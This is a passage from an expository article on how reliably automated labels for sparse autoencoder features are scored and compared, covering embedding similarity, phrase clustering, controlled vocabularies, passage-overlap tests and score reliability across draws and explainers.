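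For each feature, the explainer received up to 30 activating passages and wrote a one-sentence label. The scorer then received the label and a passage from a separate set of articles, and predicted whether the feature would respond to the passage. Delisle and Tan used the relative probability of the scorer's "yes" and "no" answers as a rating and calculated the AUC. They tested each label on up to 50 activating passages and 50 random non-activating ones. In a harder version, the non-activating passages were ones that activated a closely related feature.

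The harder passages lowered the average score for the random sample of features in all eight models, whichever model wrote the labels:

| Explainer and scorer | Random passages | Harder passages |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen explains, Mistral scores | 0.79 | 0.68 |
| Mistral explains, Qwen scores | 0.76 | 0.68 |

These are averages over the eight models' standard SAEs. Since guessing scores 0.5, the labels lose more than a third of their advantage over guessing in the first row and almost a third in the second. They still help predict which of two related features will respond, but much less than the scores on random passages suggest. The drop is much smaller than in the legal example, where the harder passages were chosen to fit the wrong label. A related feature's passages may fit the label or differ in ways the label already captures.

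For the 100 most important features in GPT-2, the average score was 0.47 when Qwen wrote the labels and Mistral scored them, and 0.67 when the models swapped roles. Because the swap changed both the writer and the scorer, Qwen may have written worse labels, or Mistral may have been worse at using them. Each model would have to score both sets of labels to distinguish these possibilities.

### When the label isn't to blame

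There is good evidence that the choice of scorer matters. In *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, simulation scores were higher on average with Claude 3.5 Sonnet as the scorer than with Llama 3.1 70B. Puri and colleagues compared several models' ratings of sentences with those of GPT-4o. When GPT-4o rated a sentence as clearly expressing what the label described, GPT-4o mini gave the same rating 79 percent of the time, and the smallest Llama model did so only 21 percent of the time. When GPT-4o rated a sentence as partly expressing it, GPT-4o mini agreed 45 percent of the time. These figures measure agreement rather than accuracy, because GPT-4o can also be wrong, but a small model that disagrees that often is probably misreading many of the labels or sentences.

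A label can also score low because of the feature itself. In some language models, a few extremely large activations make one direction account for most of the variation in a layer. Delisle and Tan found that SAEs reconstruct this direction from a somewhat arbitrary set of features, which differs between training runs. In GPT-2, an average of 47 of the 50 most important features had no match in a second run. Such features may have little meaning for a label to describe.

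They then retrained the SAEs with that direction removed from the input. On random passages, scores for the most important features rose clearly in five of the eight models and slightly in a sixth, whichever model wrote the labels. The GPT-2 averages rose from 0.47 and 0.67 to 0.73 and 0.72. The explainers and scorers were the same as before, so the low scores had come at least partly from the features. But scores for Llama-3.1-8B, which were already high, fell from 0.84 to 0.74 when Qwen wrote the labels. When Mistral wrote the labels, two of the five models with clear gains scored slightly lower than before on the harder passages.

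A label can also score well when the feature fails to respond to much of the text that fits the label. Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, tested for this without using labels, so that a bad label couldn't affect the result. For each feature, they gave GPT-4.1-mini fifteen passages that activate it and asked for ten new texts like them. Sensitivity is the share of the new texts that activate the feature. In early trials, adding the feature's label to the request made the new texts less likely to activate the feature, apparently because some labels were too general.

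In an SAE with about a million features, 1,347 of the tested features had label scores of at least 0.9. Of these, 82 had a sensitivity of 0.5 or less, including 23 with 0.2 or less. Human judges, who didn't know where the texts came from, compared some of the new texts that had failed to activate a feature with passages that did activate it. They rated 79 percent of the failed texts indistinguishable from the activating passages, compared with 83 percent of texts that did activate the feature. Most of the failed texts were therefore good imitations, even though the features didn't activate on them.

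About 6 percent of the high-scoring features did not respond to at least half of the new texts. The share for the whole SAE could differ, because Tian and colleagues excluded most of the features they had sampled. They dropped rare features and those that stopped responding to shortened passages.

Text that fits a label may not activate the feature, either because the label is too broad or because the feature is insensitive. A narrower label solves the problem for the "can't" feature. For many insensitive features, however, people can't see any difference between the texts that activate the feature and those that don't, so it is unclear how to improve the label.

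One known cause of low sensitivity is feature absorption, in which a general feature stops responding where a more specific one responds instead. A feature for mathematics might not respond to algebra because another feature does. The accurate label would be "mathematics except algebra", but an explainer that receives only activating passages is unlikely to mention the exception. Tian and colleagues also found that larger SAEs had less sensitive features. Average sensitivity was 0.92 to 0.94 in SAEs with about 65,000 features, and 0.85 to 0.87 in those with about a million.

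## How can one decide whether two feature labels name the same concept?

Hooper's measure counts the headings that two indexers have in common, which is easy when both choose from the same list. Explainers write free text, and two labels for the same feature almost never match word for word. Van der Ben and colleagues give a typical example. The model Gemini Flash labeled one feature of Pythia-160M, a small language model, five times. Each time it received a different random sample of ten passages from the 100 that activate the feature most strongly. These are the labels as printed, one of which breaks off:

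| Sample | Label |
|---|---|
| A | "Academic paper sections like Abstract and Introduction" |
| B | "Formal or technical documents, including scientific paper abstracts, legal" |
| C | "Technical questions or discussions, often from forums" |
| D | "Formal or technical documents, such as academic papers" |
| E | "Technical discussions, problem-solving, or academic content" |

If each label counts as one heading, Hooper's measure is 0 for all ten pairs. Counting each word as a heading doesn't help much. B and D share 4 of 13 distinct words, for a score of 0.31, and A and C share none. C and E share 3 of 10 distinct words, but one of the three is "or". "Paper" in B and "papers" in D count as different words.

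Van der Ben and colleagues consider all five labels to be about formal or technical writing. That seems right for B and D, but a forum question is not much like an academic abstract. A researcher could ask another language model whether two labels agree, as Meng and colleagues did, but this would still require a rule for what counts as the same. At least four other methods are more explicit: comparing the labels' embeddings, clustering their phrases, translating them into a controlled vocabulary, and checking which passages they fit.

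### Comparing text embeddings

Labels with similar meanings should get similar lists of numbers from an embedding model. The usual way to compare two lists, $u$ and $v$, is their cosine similarity:

$$\cos(u,v) = \frac{\sum_i u_i v_i}{\sqrt{\sum_i u_i^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_i v_i^2}}$$

The cosine is 1 if the lists point in the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles. Van der Ben and colleagues got one list per label by averaging the output of a model called E5-small-v2 over the label's tokens. The average cosine over the ten pairs of labels above was 0.883.

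They also used BERTScore, which compares tokens instead of whole labels. It pairs each token in one label with the most similar token in the other and averages the similarities. Doing this in both directions gives a precision and a recall, which combine into an F1 score. BERTScore is therefore a version of Rolling's measure that gives partial credit for near matches, such as "questions" and "discussions".

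Both methods typically err by giving high scores to labels that mean different things. Van der Ben and colleagues describe a feature of a larger model, Apertus-8B, that received a label from each of four collections of text. The labels were about titles and headings, the end of a phrase, passive constructions with "by", and comments in assembly language (a low-level programming language). The researchers see no obvious common concept in these labels, yet their average cosine was 0.814 and their average BERTScore was 0.836.

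Embeddings may also miss a short qualification that changes what a label predicts. "Mathematics" and "mathematics except algebra" would probably have a high cosine similarity, but they make opposite predictions about whether the feature activates on a passage about algebra.

### What unrelated labels score

A cosine of 0.814 sounds high, but for this model it isn't. According to the model's documentation, Hugging Face's *e5 small v2*, its cosines typically fall between about 0.7 and 1.0, and only their relative order matters. GiliGold, in *cosine similarity very high for any pair of sentences*, tried a related E5 model on texts that have little or nothing to do with each other:

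| Texts | Cosine |
|---|---|
| "how are you feeling?" and "I was born in 1933, germany" | 0.760 |
| "armadillo" and "read" | 0.793 |
| "glass" and "smelly" | 0.839 |
| "beautiful" and "wound" | 0.847 |

The labels for the Apertus feature were therefore about as similar, on average, as an armadillo and reading, or glass and a bad smell. The comparison is rough because the models differ. Pairs of single words also scored higher than pairs of sentences in GiliGold's examples, so unrelated feature labels, which are usually short phrases, could score differently from either.

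The high scores come from the way developers train these models. In training, the model receives a text $q$, a matching text $p$ and several texts that don't match. The training objective, called InfoNCE, is to make this quantity small:

$$-\log\frac{e^{\cos(q,p)/\tau}}{\sum_j e^{\cos(q,p_j)/\tau}}$$

The sum covers the matching text and all the others, and $\tau$ is the temperature, which is set to 0.01 for E5. Suppose the matching text has a cosine of 0.85 and another text has 0.80. Dividing the difference of 0.05 by 0.01 gives 5, so the match counts $e^5$, or about 148, times as much as the other text. Training then does little to push the other text further away. At a temperature of 0.05, the match would count only 2.7 times as much, and training would continue to separate them.

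In the discussion *Embeddings and Cosine Similarity*, a developer of E5 says that a common family of embedding models uses a temperature of 0.05 by default, and that E5's lower temperature seemed to improve ranking while squeezing the cosines into a narrow range. Other models have the same problem. A user in *Cosine Similarity is always HIGH*, which is about a different model, had not yet found a model without it. Researchers therefore need to measure a baseline for whichever model they use.

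Rescaling the cosines doesn't provide a baseline. The E5 developer suggested that GiliGold and other users replace each cosine $s$ with $2(s-0.85)/(1.0-0.7)$, which spreads the values between about −1 and 1. The Pythia labels' 0.883 becomes 0.22 and the Apertus labels' 0.814 becomes −0.24. The gap is wider, but the order is the same, and the midpoint of 0.85 comes from the model's usual range, not from data about feature labels. A user in *Embeddings and Cosine Similarity* instead set the lowest cosine in a list to 0 and the highest to 1. "Cat" and "clock" then scored 0, but only because the other words on the list were "mouse" and "house".

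A better baseline is the cosine between labels that the same explainer wrote for different features, with the same instructions. Explainers reuse phrases such as "often from" and "descriptions of", which probably raises the cosine between any two labels. Van der Ben and colleagues report no such baseline, so it is hard to tell how much of their 0.883 reflects shared meaning.

Suppose the baseline were 0.80. A cosine of 0.85 could then be corrected in the same way that kappa corrects for chance:

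$$\frac{0.85-0.80}{1-0.80} = 0.25$$

With a baseline of 0.85, the corrected score for a cosine of 0.85 would be 0. A cosine of 1 may also be too strict a standard for perfect agreement, since paraphrases of the same label averaged only about 0.94 in van der Ben and colleagues' study. With a baseline of 0.80 and a ceiling of 0.94, the corrected score for 0.85 would be 0.36.

Averages can hide a lot of overlap between the two kinds of pairs. A simple check is how often a random pair of labels for the same feature has a higher cosine than a random pair for different features. This is the AUC again, and it uses only the order of the scores, as E5's developers recommend. However, most pairs of features are unrelated, so a high AUC might show only that labels for the same feature share a topic. Comparing labels for two features that both respond to legal text would be a harder test, for the same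 reason that legal passages without citations are a harder test of a label about citations.

### Clustering phrases

One label may contain several ideas, which a single cosine similarity blends together. Kim and colleagues' system, DECODE, instead compares labels phrase by phrase. Three explainers label each feature, and a program uses grammatical structure to split each label into phrases.

Next, a clustering program compares the phrases' embeddings. It starts with each phrase in its own cluster and repeatedly merges the two clusters whose phrases are most similar on average, until no two clusters are similar enough to merge. The phrase closest to the others in its cluster serves as the cluster's description. For one feature, that phrase was the word "missing".

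The consensus score gives each explainer the same total weight, however much it writes. If explainer $e$ writes $p_e$ phrases, each has a weight of $1/p_e$. For $N$ explainers, the score of cluster $C_k$ is

$$S_k = \frac{|E_k|-1}{N-1}\sum_{(e,j)\in C_k}\frac{1}{p_e}$$

where $|E_k|$ is the number of different explainers with a phrase in the cluster, and the sum adds the weights of all its phrases. The fraction in front is 0 if only one explainer contributed and 1 if all of them did. The score for the feature is the sum of the cluster scores divided by the number of explainers:

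$$S = \frac{1}{N}\sum_k S_k$$

Each phrase's score is the fraction of the other explainers who have a phrase in the same cluster. The formula averages these scores over each explainer's phrases and then over the explainers.

Suppose one explainer writes "court citations, or formal legal writing", which splits into two phrases with a weight of 0.5 each. Another writes "references to court cases" and a third writes "legal documents", and these phrases each have a weight of 1. The program puts "court citations" with "references to court cases", and "formal legal writing" with "legal documents". Each cluster then has phrases from two of the three explainers, so

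$$S_1 = S_2 = \frac{2-1}{3-1}\,(0.5+1) = 0.75$$

$$S = \frac{0.75+0.75}{3} = 0.5$$

If the explainer that gave two phrases had given only "court citations", the score would have been 0.33. Adding "formal legal writing" raises it to 0.5, even though the other two explainers agree with each other no more than before. An explainer can therefore raise the consensus score by listing several possibilities, without being more certain about any of them.

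With only two explainers, and phrases that match one to one, the score is the average of the shares of their phrases that matched. If one explainer gives 10 phrases, the other gives 8, and 6 match, the score is (0.60 + 0.75)/2, or 0.675, compared with 0.667 for Rolling's measure. The formula is therefore similar to the older measures, and most of the difficulty is deciding what counts as a match.

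Clustering typically goes wrong by merging too many phrases or too few. In the law example, a looser threshold could put all four phrases in one cluster and raise the score from 0.5 to 1, while a stricter threshold could leave each phrase on its own and lower the score to 0. Kim and colleagues choose the threshold with a criterion based on the similarities between clusters, which doesn't test whether people would say the merged phrases mean the same thing.

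Splitting can cause errors too. If the program separated "mathematics" from "except algebra", the first phrase would match a label that was only "mathematics", and the exception would count as a separate idea. This score also needs a baseline, which researchers could get by calculating the consensus among labels taken from three unrelated features.

### Translating labels into a controlled vocabulary

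Libraries dealt with the variety of free text by using a fixed list of headings, and the same solution could work for feature labels. A person or program would assign headings to each label as if it were a very short document. One could then compare the labels' headings using Hooper's measure.

MeSH is a biomedical vocabulary, so it would be a poor choice for most features. Medelyan, Witten and Milne, in *Topic Indexing with Wikipedia*, suggest a broader one, the names of Wikipedia's articles. There were about two million when they wrote, enough to cover the terminology of nearly any document collection, so no one would have to build a special list.

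For example, "court citations" and "references to case law" might both become *Case citation*, which would give a score of 1 although the labels have no word in common. Label A of the Pythia feature might become *Academic publishing*, *Abstract* and *Introduction*, while label D might become *Academic publishing* and *Technical writing*. They would share one heading out of four distinct ones, so Hooper's measure would be 0.25. Unlike a cosine, this score is easy to explain, because anyone can see which headings matched.

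The typical error in translating labels into subject headings is to treat different labels as the same because the vocabulary has no heading for the difference. For the feature that responds to "can't" but not to "won't" or "don't", a translator might well assign *Contraction* to both the published label and a corrected one, which would give them a perfect score. Subject vocabularies describe topics, but many features respond to spellings, punctuation or positions in a sentence, so this problem would probably be common.

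Translation also introduces its own disagreements. In *Qualitative analysis of manual annotations of clinical text with SNOMED CT*, Miñarro-Giménez, Martínez-Costa and colleagues studied why coders disagreed when they translated clinical texts into SNOMED CT, a medical terminology with about 300,000 codes. They warn that such coding is prone to disagreement. Suppose each label gets one heading, and a translator gives two equivalent labels the same heading only 80 percent of the time. Explainers who agreed perfectly would still score no more than 0.80 on average.

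Researchers could estimate this loss by translating paraphrases of the same label. The translator shouldn't know which paraphrases belong together, because that knowledge might encourage matching headings. The result would still depend on the vocabulary, as Soler Monreal and Gil-Leiva found with human indexers.

### Applying both labels to the same passages

Two labels mean the same thing for practical purposes if they lead to the same predictions about where a feature responds. To test this, a researcher gives a scorer one label and a set of passages, and records which passages fit the label. The researcher repeats this with the other label in a separate request, then compares the two sets of matching passages using Hooper's measure, with passages in place of headings.

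Either the detection prompt or the purity prompt that van der Ben and colleagues used would work for this. The choice could affect the result, because two labels may match on the clearest cases but differ on borderline ones. The purity prompt tells the scorer to choose the lower rating if uncertain, so it would tend to exclude borderline cases.

Suppose that, out of 1,000 passages, label A of the Pythia feature fits 40, label C fits 60, and both fit only 2. Hooper's measure is then 2/98, or about 0.02. That would be good evidence that the labels name different concepts, even if their embeddings were similar.

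Errors by the scorer can make equivalent labels seem different. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 passages fit a label, and that the scorer accepts 90 of them along with 45 of the other 900. If the researcher ran the same label twice and the errors were independent, each run would accept 135 passages, but the two runs would share only about 83. Hooper's measure would be 83/187, or about 0.45, for a label compared with itself. A model's errors are probably not that independent, since it tends to misread the same passages in the same way. Still, a score of 0.45 between two labels is hard to interpret until someone has run one label twice or compared it with a paraphrase.

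The score also depends on which passages are used. If a concept appears in one passage in a thousand, a random sample of 1,000 will contain about one example, and the score will depend almost entirely on that passage. Adding passages that activate the feature gives more cases where one label might apply and the other might not, but the score then depends on how many the researcher adds.

Different concepts can also pick out the same passages because they occur together. "Court citations" and "extracts from court judgments" might fit the same passages in a collection where only judgments cite cases. A newspaper article that cites a case would fit only the first label. Using short passages, or marking individual words as in fuzzing, should reduce this problem because it leaves less room for two concepts to appear together.

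The main drawback of testing labels on passages is the amount of computation. Comparing three labels for each of 16,384 features takes 49,152 cosines, which a computer can calculate quickly. Testing every label on 100 passages takes about 4.9 million judgments by a language model. Search engines face a similar problem, and the E5 developer who replied to GiliGold and other users says they commonly use embeddings to find the most promising documents, then a slower, better model to rank them. Researchers could likewise use cosines to sort the pairs of labels, then test only a sample from each level of similarity on passages. The sample should include pairs with high cosines, since the labels for the Apertus feature show that a high cosine can be wrong.

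### When one label is broader than the other

Suppose one explainer labels a feature "law" and another labels it "court citations". Out of 1,000 passages, "law" fits 50, and "court citations" fits 10 of those 50 and no others. Hooper's measure is 10/50, or 0.20. Two labels that each fit 30 passages and have 10 in common would also score 0.20, although neither is a special case of the other.

Dividing the number of shared passages by each label's total separates these cases. The result is 0.20 for "law" and 1.00 for "court citations", compared with 0.33 for both of the overlapping labels. The 1.00 shows that "court citations" is the narrower label. Cosine similarity can't show this because it is the same in both directions.

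Indexing researchers have dealt with the same problem. Iivonen's concept counts can give full credit to a broader term matched with a narrower one, and Soler Monreal and Gil-Leiva give near matches half credit. Medelyan and Witten (2006), in *Measuring inter-indexer consistency using a thesaurus*, object that earlier studies ignored how terms are related in meaning. They represent each indexer's terms as a list of numbers, compare the lists by cosine, and extend the measure to include relationships between terms.

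Without those relationships, and with a 1 for every term an indexer used, the cosine is the number of shared terms divided by the square root of the product of the two totals. For totals of 10 and 8 with 6 shared, that is 6/√80, or 0.67, almost the same as Rolling's measure. Adding relationships makes more difference. In a simplified example, which is not Medelyan and Witten's own, one indexer uses only *law* and the other only *court citations*. Their lists are (1, 0) and (0, 1), and the cosine is 0. If each term also gives a weight of 0.5 to the related one, the lists become (1, 0.5) and (0.5, 1):

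$$\cos = \frac{0.5+0.5}{1.25} = 0.8$$

Giving a related term half weight produces much more than half credit. If weight passes only from the narrower term to the broader one, the cosine is 0.45. Both rules are reasonable, so a study that gives partial credit should state its rule and report the score without partial credit too.

Karlsson, Gøeg and colleagues (2014), in *Semantic Krippendorff's α for measuring inter-rater agreement in SNOMED CT coding studies*, take a different approach, using the hierarchy in which SNOMED CT arranges its concepts. To get the distance between two codes for Krippendorff's alpha, they find the nearest concept that includes both, count the levels from each code up to that concept, and square the larger count:

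$$d = \max(n_1, n_2)^2$$

For example, SNOMED CT lists both *blood pressure* and *non-invasive arterial pressure* as things one can observe. The larger count is 2, so the distance between them is 2², or 4. *Blood pressure taking* is a procedure, and the only concept that includes both it and *blood pressure* is the one at the top of the hierarchy. The counts are 3 and 5, so the distance is 5², or 25.

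Karlsson and colleagues tested the measure on 490 procedure codes that two people had translated from another classification into SNOMED CT. The two people chose the same code 72 percent of the time. The researchers also compared one person's codes with two artificial sets that had the same number of exact matches. In one set the mismatches included typical novice errors, and in the other they were random codes:

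| Comparison | Ordinary alpha | Alpha with distances |
|---|---|---|
| Two people | 0.72 | 0.89 |
| One person and novice errors | 0.72 | 0.84 |
| One person and random codes | 0.72 | 0.47 |

Ordinary alpha counts all mismatches equally, so it couldn't distinguish the three comparisons. The version that weights mismatches by the distance between codes shows that when the two people disagreed, they usually chose closely related codes.

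One novice error was confusing *needle biopsy of kidney*, a procedure, with *kidney biopsy sample*, a specimen. An embedding model would probably give these a high cosine similarity because their wording is almost the same. The hierarchy separates them, but its distances can miss other differences. Karlsson and colleagues point out that *decreased breath sounds* and *absent breath sounds* have a distance of 1, and so do *bone marrow finding* and *respiratory finding*. Another measure, which also considers how specific the shared parent concept is, gives the first pair a similarity of 0.89 and the second 0.32.

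Karlsson and colleagues conclude that the distance measure should suit its purpose. For someone who wants a list of every feature related to law, "law" and "court citations" work almost equally well. For someone who wants to predict which legal passages will activate a feature, the two labels are very different, and scoring them as a near match would hide an important disagreement. Feature labels don't come with a hierarchy, but the passages they fit can provide a rough one. A label is probably broader than another if it fits nearly all of the other's passages and many more.

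## How far do independently written feature labels agree, and do similar labels score alike?

Two explainers that read the same passages tend to write somewhat similar labels, but the published figures don't show how much of that similarity would exist between any two labels. Similar labels also don't reliably get similar scores. In one case, the same label scored 0.729 with one sample of passages and −0.008 with another.

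### Changing one thing at a time

Van der Ben and colleagues wanted to know whether researchers can compare label scores from different papers. They took SAE features from two language models, Pythia-160M and the much larger Apertus-8B, and scored the labels by simulation, detection, fuzzing and purity. Then they changed one part of the procedure at a time:

| What changed | Versions |
|---|---|
| Text collection | The Pile (varied text, used to train both SAEs), C4 (web pages), Wikipedia, and computer code from GitHub |
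| Draw | Five random samples of ten passages, from the 100 that activate the feature most strongly |
| Explainer | Gemini Flash and GPT-4o mini, with the same ten passages |
| Wording | The original label and three paraphrases by Gemini Flash |

Each experiment covered 159 to 267 features per model, and Gemini Flash did all the scoring. The explainer experiment is closest to an inter-indexer study. The draw experiment is like having an indexer repeat earlier work, except that the explainer is given different passages each time.

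### How similar the labels were

The average cosine similarity between labels for the same feature was:

| What changed | Pythia-160M | Apertus-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Text collection | 0.840 | 0.824 |
| Explainer | 0.853 | 0.841 |
| Draw | 0.892 | 0.878 |
| Wording | 0.942 | 0.949 |

Labels were more similar when one explainer read different passages than when two explainers read the same passages. Iivonen found the same pattern in human indexers, who agreed more with their own earlier work than with one another. Some of the difference here may be stylistic, since GPT-4o mini tends to write longer labels than Gemini Flash.

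Van der Ben and colleagues give no baseline for labels of different features, but their figures suggest some limits. Paraphrases score roughly as high as labels in full agreement would. Labels for different features should be no more similar, on average, than labels for the same feature from different text collections, so the baseline for Apertus is probably no higher than 0.824.

Suppose it is 0.82. On a scale from that baseline to the paraphrases' 0.949, the two explainers' agreement on Apertus is

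$$\frac{0.841-0.82}{0.949-0.82} = 0.16$$

GiliGold got about 0.76 for two unrelated sentences with a related model. If the baseline is 0.76, the result is 0.43. A cosine of 0.841 could therefore mean that the explainers hardly agreed or that they agreed moderately well.

### How well the scores repeat

To see whether a feature keeps its score when the procedure changes, van der Ben and colleagues used the intraclass correlation coefficient (ICC):

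$$\mathrm{ICC} = \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{between}}}{\sigma^2_{\text{between}}+\sigma^2_{\text{within}}}$$

The first variance measures how much the features' typical scores differ. The second measures how much a single feature's score varies between versions of the procedure. If typical scores have a standard deviation of 0.2 and repeated scores for one feature have a standard deviation of 0.1, the ICC is 0.04/(0.04 + 0.01), or 0.80. If the repeated scores have a standard deviation of 0.4 instead, the ICC falls to 0.20. An ICC of 0 means that two scores for the same feature are no more alike than scores for two different features, though an estimate from real data can be slightly below 0. Van der Ben and colleagues call an ICC under 0.50 poor and one of 0.75 or higher good.

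In the results, the first figure in each cell is for Pythia and the second for Apertus:

| What changed | Simulation | Detection | Fuzzing | Purity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text collection | 0.03, 0.16 | 0.15, 0.41 | 0.08, 0.02 | 0.12, 0.11 |
| Draw | −0.02, −0.05 | 0.18, 0.07 | 0.35, 0.16 | −0.01, −0.08 |
| Explainer | 0.57, 0.44 | 0.75, 0.85 | 0.30, 0.13 | 0.48, 0.29 |
| Wording | 0.86, 0.93 | 0.82, 0.93 | 0.24, 0.27 | 0.65, 0.85 |

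The sharpest contrast is between simulation across draws, at −0.021 and −0.049, and detection across explainers, at 0.747 and 0.846. Most of this contrast comes from whether the draw or the explainer changed, rather than from the choice of test. Detection is also poor across draws, and simulation does much better across explainers than across draws.

This is probably because the test passages stay the same when the explainer or the wording changes, but a new draw replaces them. If the passages are confusing, they lower both labels' scores equally, and the feature keeps its rank relative to the others.

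Low agreement across text collections is easier to excuse. A feature for programming syntax, for example, has little to respond to in an encyclopedia. Of the 258 Pythia features that responded to something in the Pile sample, 43 responded to nothing in the Wikipedia sample. But Van der Ben and colleagues point out that agreement was also poor between the Pile and C4, which are both general collections.

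Despite the high figures for detection, the ten Pythia features with the best detection scores under one explainer had only about one feature in common with the best ten under the other. When only the wording changed, the two lists had nine in common. Ties may partly explain the small overlap between explainers. Detection used ten activating and ten random passages, so scores move in steps of 0.05, and many features probably had the same score.

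Fuzzing did badly even when only the wording changed. Its average scores were between about 0.51 and 0.57, where guessing gives 0.50, so the scorer could hardly use the labels. With every feature near chance, the ICC has little real difference between features to detect. The low figures may therefore reflect this version of the test more than fuzzing in general. In an earlier study, fuzzing agreed with human ratings better than simulation or detection did.

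### Why the draws differ so much

The average simulation score also changed from draw to draw, which is odd:

| Draw | Pythia-160M | Apertus-8B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.206 | 0.151 |
| 2 | 0.273 | 0.205 |
| 3 | 0.522 | 0.459 |
| 4 | 0.081 | 0.085 |
| 5 | −0.124 | −0.128 |

The averages differ by more than half a point between draws, and the draws rank in the same order for both models. If each feature had its own independent sample of passages, chance differences would mostly cancel out over 150 or more features, and the averages would differ by a few hundredths. Something common to all the features must have changed between draws. Perhaps the same random seed picked the same positions from every feature's list of 100 passages.

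The version of the ICC used for draws counts a shift in all the scores as variation within features, which lowers the ICC. A rough calculation from the published averages and standard deviations suggests that removing the shifts would raise the ICC for simulation to about 0.12 on Pythia and 0.04 on Apertus, both still very low. The rankings also suggest low agreement. A shift in all the scores leaves rankings unchanged, yet two draws usually had none of their ten best features in common on simulation.

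Van der Ben and colleagues also estimated how much each choice contributed to the variation in scores. The draw accounted for 50 percent of the variation in simulation scores on Pythia and 47 percent on Apertus. For purity scores, it accounted for 63 and 62 percent. The text collection was the largest source of variation in detection scores, at 60 and 46 percent. The explainer accounted for only 5 to 11 percent on any test. These percentages are shares of the variation from the researchers' choices and exclude differences between features. They are approximate because the researchers didn't test every combination.

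SAE design, which many papers use these scores to compare, accounted for 3 percent or less in every case except detection on Apertus, where it accounted for 15 percent. Average simulation scores for three designs on Pythia ranged from 0.602 to 0.756, a much smaller spread than between draws. Van der Ben and colleagues recommend repeating the evaluation with several draws and reporting how stable the scores are.

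How many draws would be enough? If one draw has a reliability of ICC, the average of $n$ draws has a reliability of

$$R_n = \frac{n \cdot \mathrm{ICC}}{1+(n-1)\cdot \mathrm{ICC}}$$

For detection, reaching 0.75 would take about 14 draws on Pythia and 39 on Apertus. That is a lot to run for every feature in an SAE with tens of thousands, but a researcher could do it for a sample.

### One label, five scores

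Feature 2208 of Pythia shows how little the score can have to do with the label. These are its labels and scores from the five draws:

| Draw | Label | Simulation | Detection | Purity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | "Algebraic equations, variable assignments, and mathematical expressions" | 0.251 | 0.650 | 0.395 |
| 2 | The same | 0.729 | 0.650 | 0.793 |
| 3 | "Algebraic equations, variable assignments, and mathematical problem" | 0.498 | 0.650 | 0.443 |
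| 4 | The same as 1 and 2 | −0.008 | 0.650 | 0.415 |
| 5 | "Mathematical equations and algebraic expressions, often involving multiple variables" | −0.177 | 0.650 | 0.303 |

As printed, three of the labels are identical and the other two mean nearly the same thing. Their average cosine similarity was 0.964, higher than for typical paraphrases. An explainer that produces labels this similar is almost perfectly consistent by any measure that indexing researchers use. The simulation scores nevertheless range from −0.177 to 0.729.

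The same label can't describe the same feature both well and badly, so the difference in scores must come from the test passages or the scorer. The passages are the more likely source, as van der Ben and colleagues conclude. Gemini Flash gave similar simulation scores to paraphrased labels when the passages stayed the same, so it doesn't seem to score at random.

The case therefore shows that a simulation score from a single draw is unreliable, but not that the label is accurate. The five simulation scores average only 0.26, and a scorer would also get a detection score of 0.65 by rejecting all ten random passages and accepting only three of the ten activating ones. The label may well be correct in linking the feature to algebra but omit what determines which algebra activates it.

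That would also help explain why the scores vary so much. Van der Ben and colleagues describe simulation as predicting a value for each token, but under the prompt they print, the scorer gives one number per passage. If most of the passages are about algebra, a scorer with this label has no reason to rate any of them much higher than the others. Suppose it gives three passages 8, 8 and 9, with no good basis for the extra point. The correlation is 0.94 if their actual activations are 5.0, 5.2 and 5.6, but −0.76 if they are 5.2, 5.6 and 5.0.

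This is Artstein's elephants-and-mice problem. The label may separate algebra from everything else very well, but a test made up mostly of algebra can't show it.

### Different labels with similar scores

The reverse also happens. Feature 63699 of Apertus received a different label from each text collection:

| Text collection | What the label was about | Simulation |
|---|---|---|
| The Pile | Headings, titles and introductions | 0.677 |
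| C4 | Physical properties and processes | 0.773 |
| Wikipedia | Attributing statements or beliefs to someone | 0.823 |
| GitHub code | Assembly language | 0.822 |

All four labels would seem good from the scores alone. Van der Ben and colleagues treat them as different descriptions of one underlying feature, but it is hard to think of a concept that includes both assembly language and attributed opinions.

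The researchers make a better case with a feature of Pythia whose labels were about bacteria, diseases and, in the code collection, computer viruses. They suggest that the feature captures a broad idea of a virus or infection. Simulation scores for the labels ranged from 0.694 to 0.881. The suggestion is plausible, but a feature that responded to two unrelated things, one of them found mainly in code, would produce the same scores. Testing each label on the other collections would help distinguish these explanations. If "computer viruses" did badly on the medical passages and "diseases" did badly on the code, each label would describe only part of what the feature does.

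Van der Ben and colleagues conclude that label similarity can't be used to detect unstable scores. Their averages support this, since labels from different draws were more similar than labels from different explainers but had much less stable scores. However, the passages also changed between draws. A more direct test would be to hold the passages fixed and check whether the label pairs with the highest cosines also have the closest scores. The explainer experiment has the data for this comparison, but they don't report the result.

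### Three explainers and three experts

Kim and colleagues collected labels from three explainers (Llama 3.1 70B, GPT-4o mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite) for all 16,384 features of an SAE trained on the model Gemma-2-9b. They had Llama write its labels from 20 passages per feature and took the other two sets from Neuronpedia, a public site for feature data, where the explainers had received different inputs. Some disagreement between the three could therefore come from these differences in input.

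The main text gives no average for the consensus score, so it doesn't say how far the explainers agreed. It concentrates on whether people can use the consensus to find bad labels and bad features. Three interpretability researchers each spent about two hours with the DECODE system, sorting features into five categories:

- well explained
- missed syntax, where the labels overlook a pattern in spelling or form
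- missed context, where they overlook a topic or tone
- noisy activation, where the passages have no coherent pattern
- incoherent splitting, where two features divide one concept arbitrarily

Each expert gave a final category to between 85 and 106 features by hand. A classifier trained on those decisions then sorted the rest.

The experts' totals look consistent for "well explained" (45 to 51 percent of all features) and "noisy activation" (43 to 46 percent), but not for missed syntax (70, 1,187 and 820 features). Each missed syntax total is based on only three to six manual decisions, so a slightly different idea of the category could affect hundreds of features.

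Cohen's kappa between pairs of experts ranged from 0.481 to 0.663 on the features both had judged. The experts differed mainly in how strict they were about calling a feature well explained rather than noisy. These kappas are imprecise because the three pairs had only 16, 25 and 18 features in common. DECODE is also designed to offer ambiguous features for inspection, which probably made agreement harder than it would be on a random sample.

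### What the experts' accuracy depends on

To measure how good the experts' decisions were, Kim and colleagues made a reference set of the 233 features that at least one expert had categorized by hand. One member of the research team and the language model Claude Opus 4.8 categorized these features separately, using the same evidence as the experts. The researcher then read the model's reasons and chose the final category for each feature, without seeing the experts' choices.

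This took about eight hours, so the reference set probably reflects more careful work than the experts had time for. But it is still one person's interpretation, with advice from a language model, and Kim and colleagues say it isn't independent ground truth. The researcher and Claude could also have missed any pattern that all three explainers missed.

They measured agreement with the reference set by macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for the five categories, in which a rare category counts as much as a common one:

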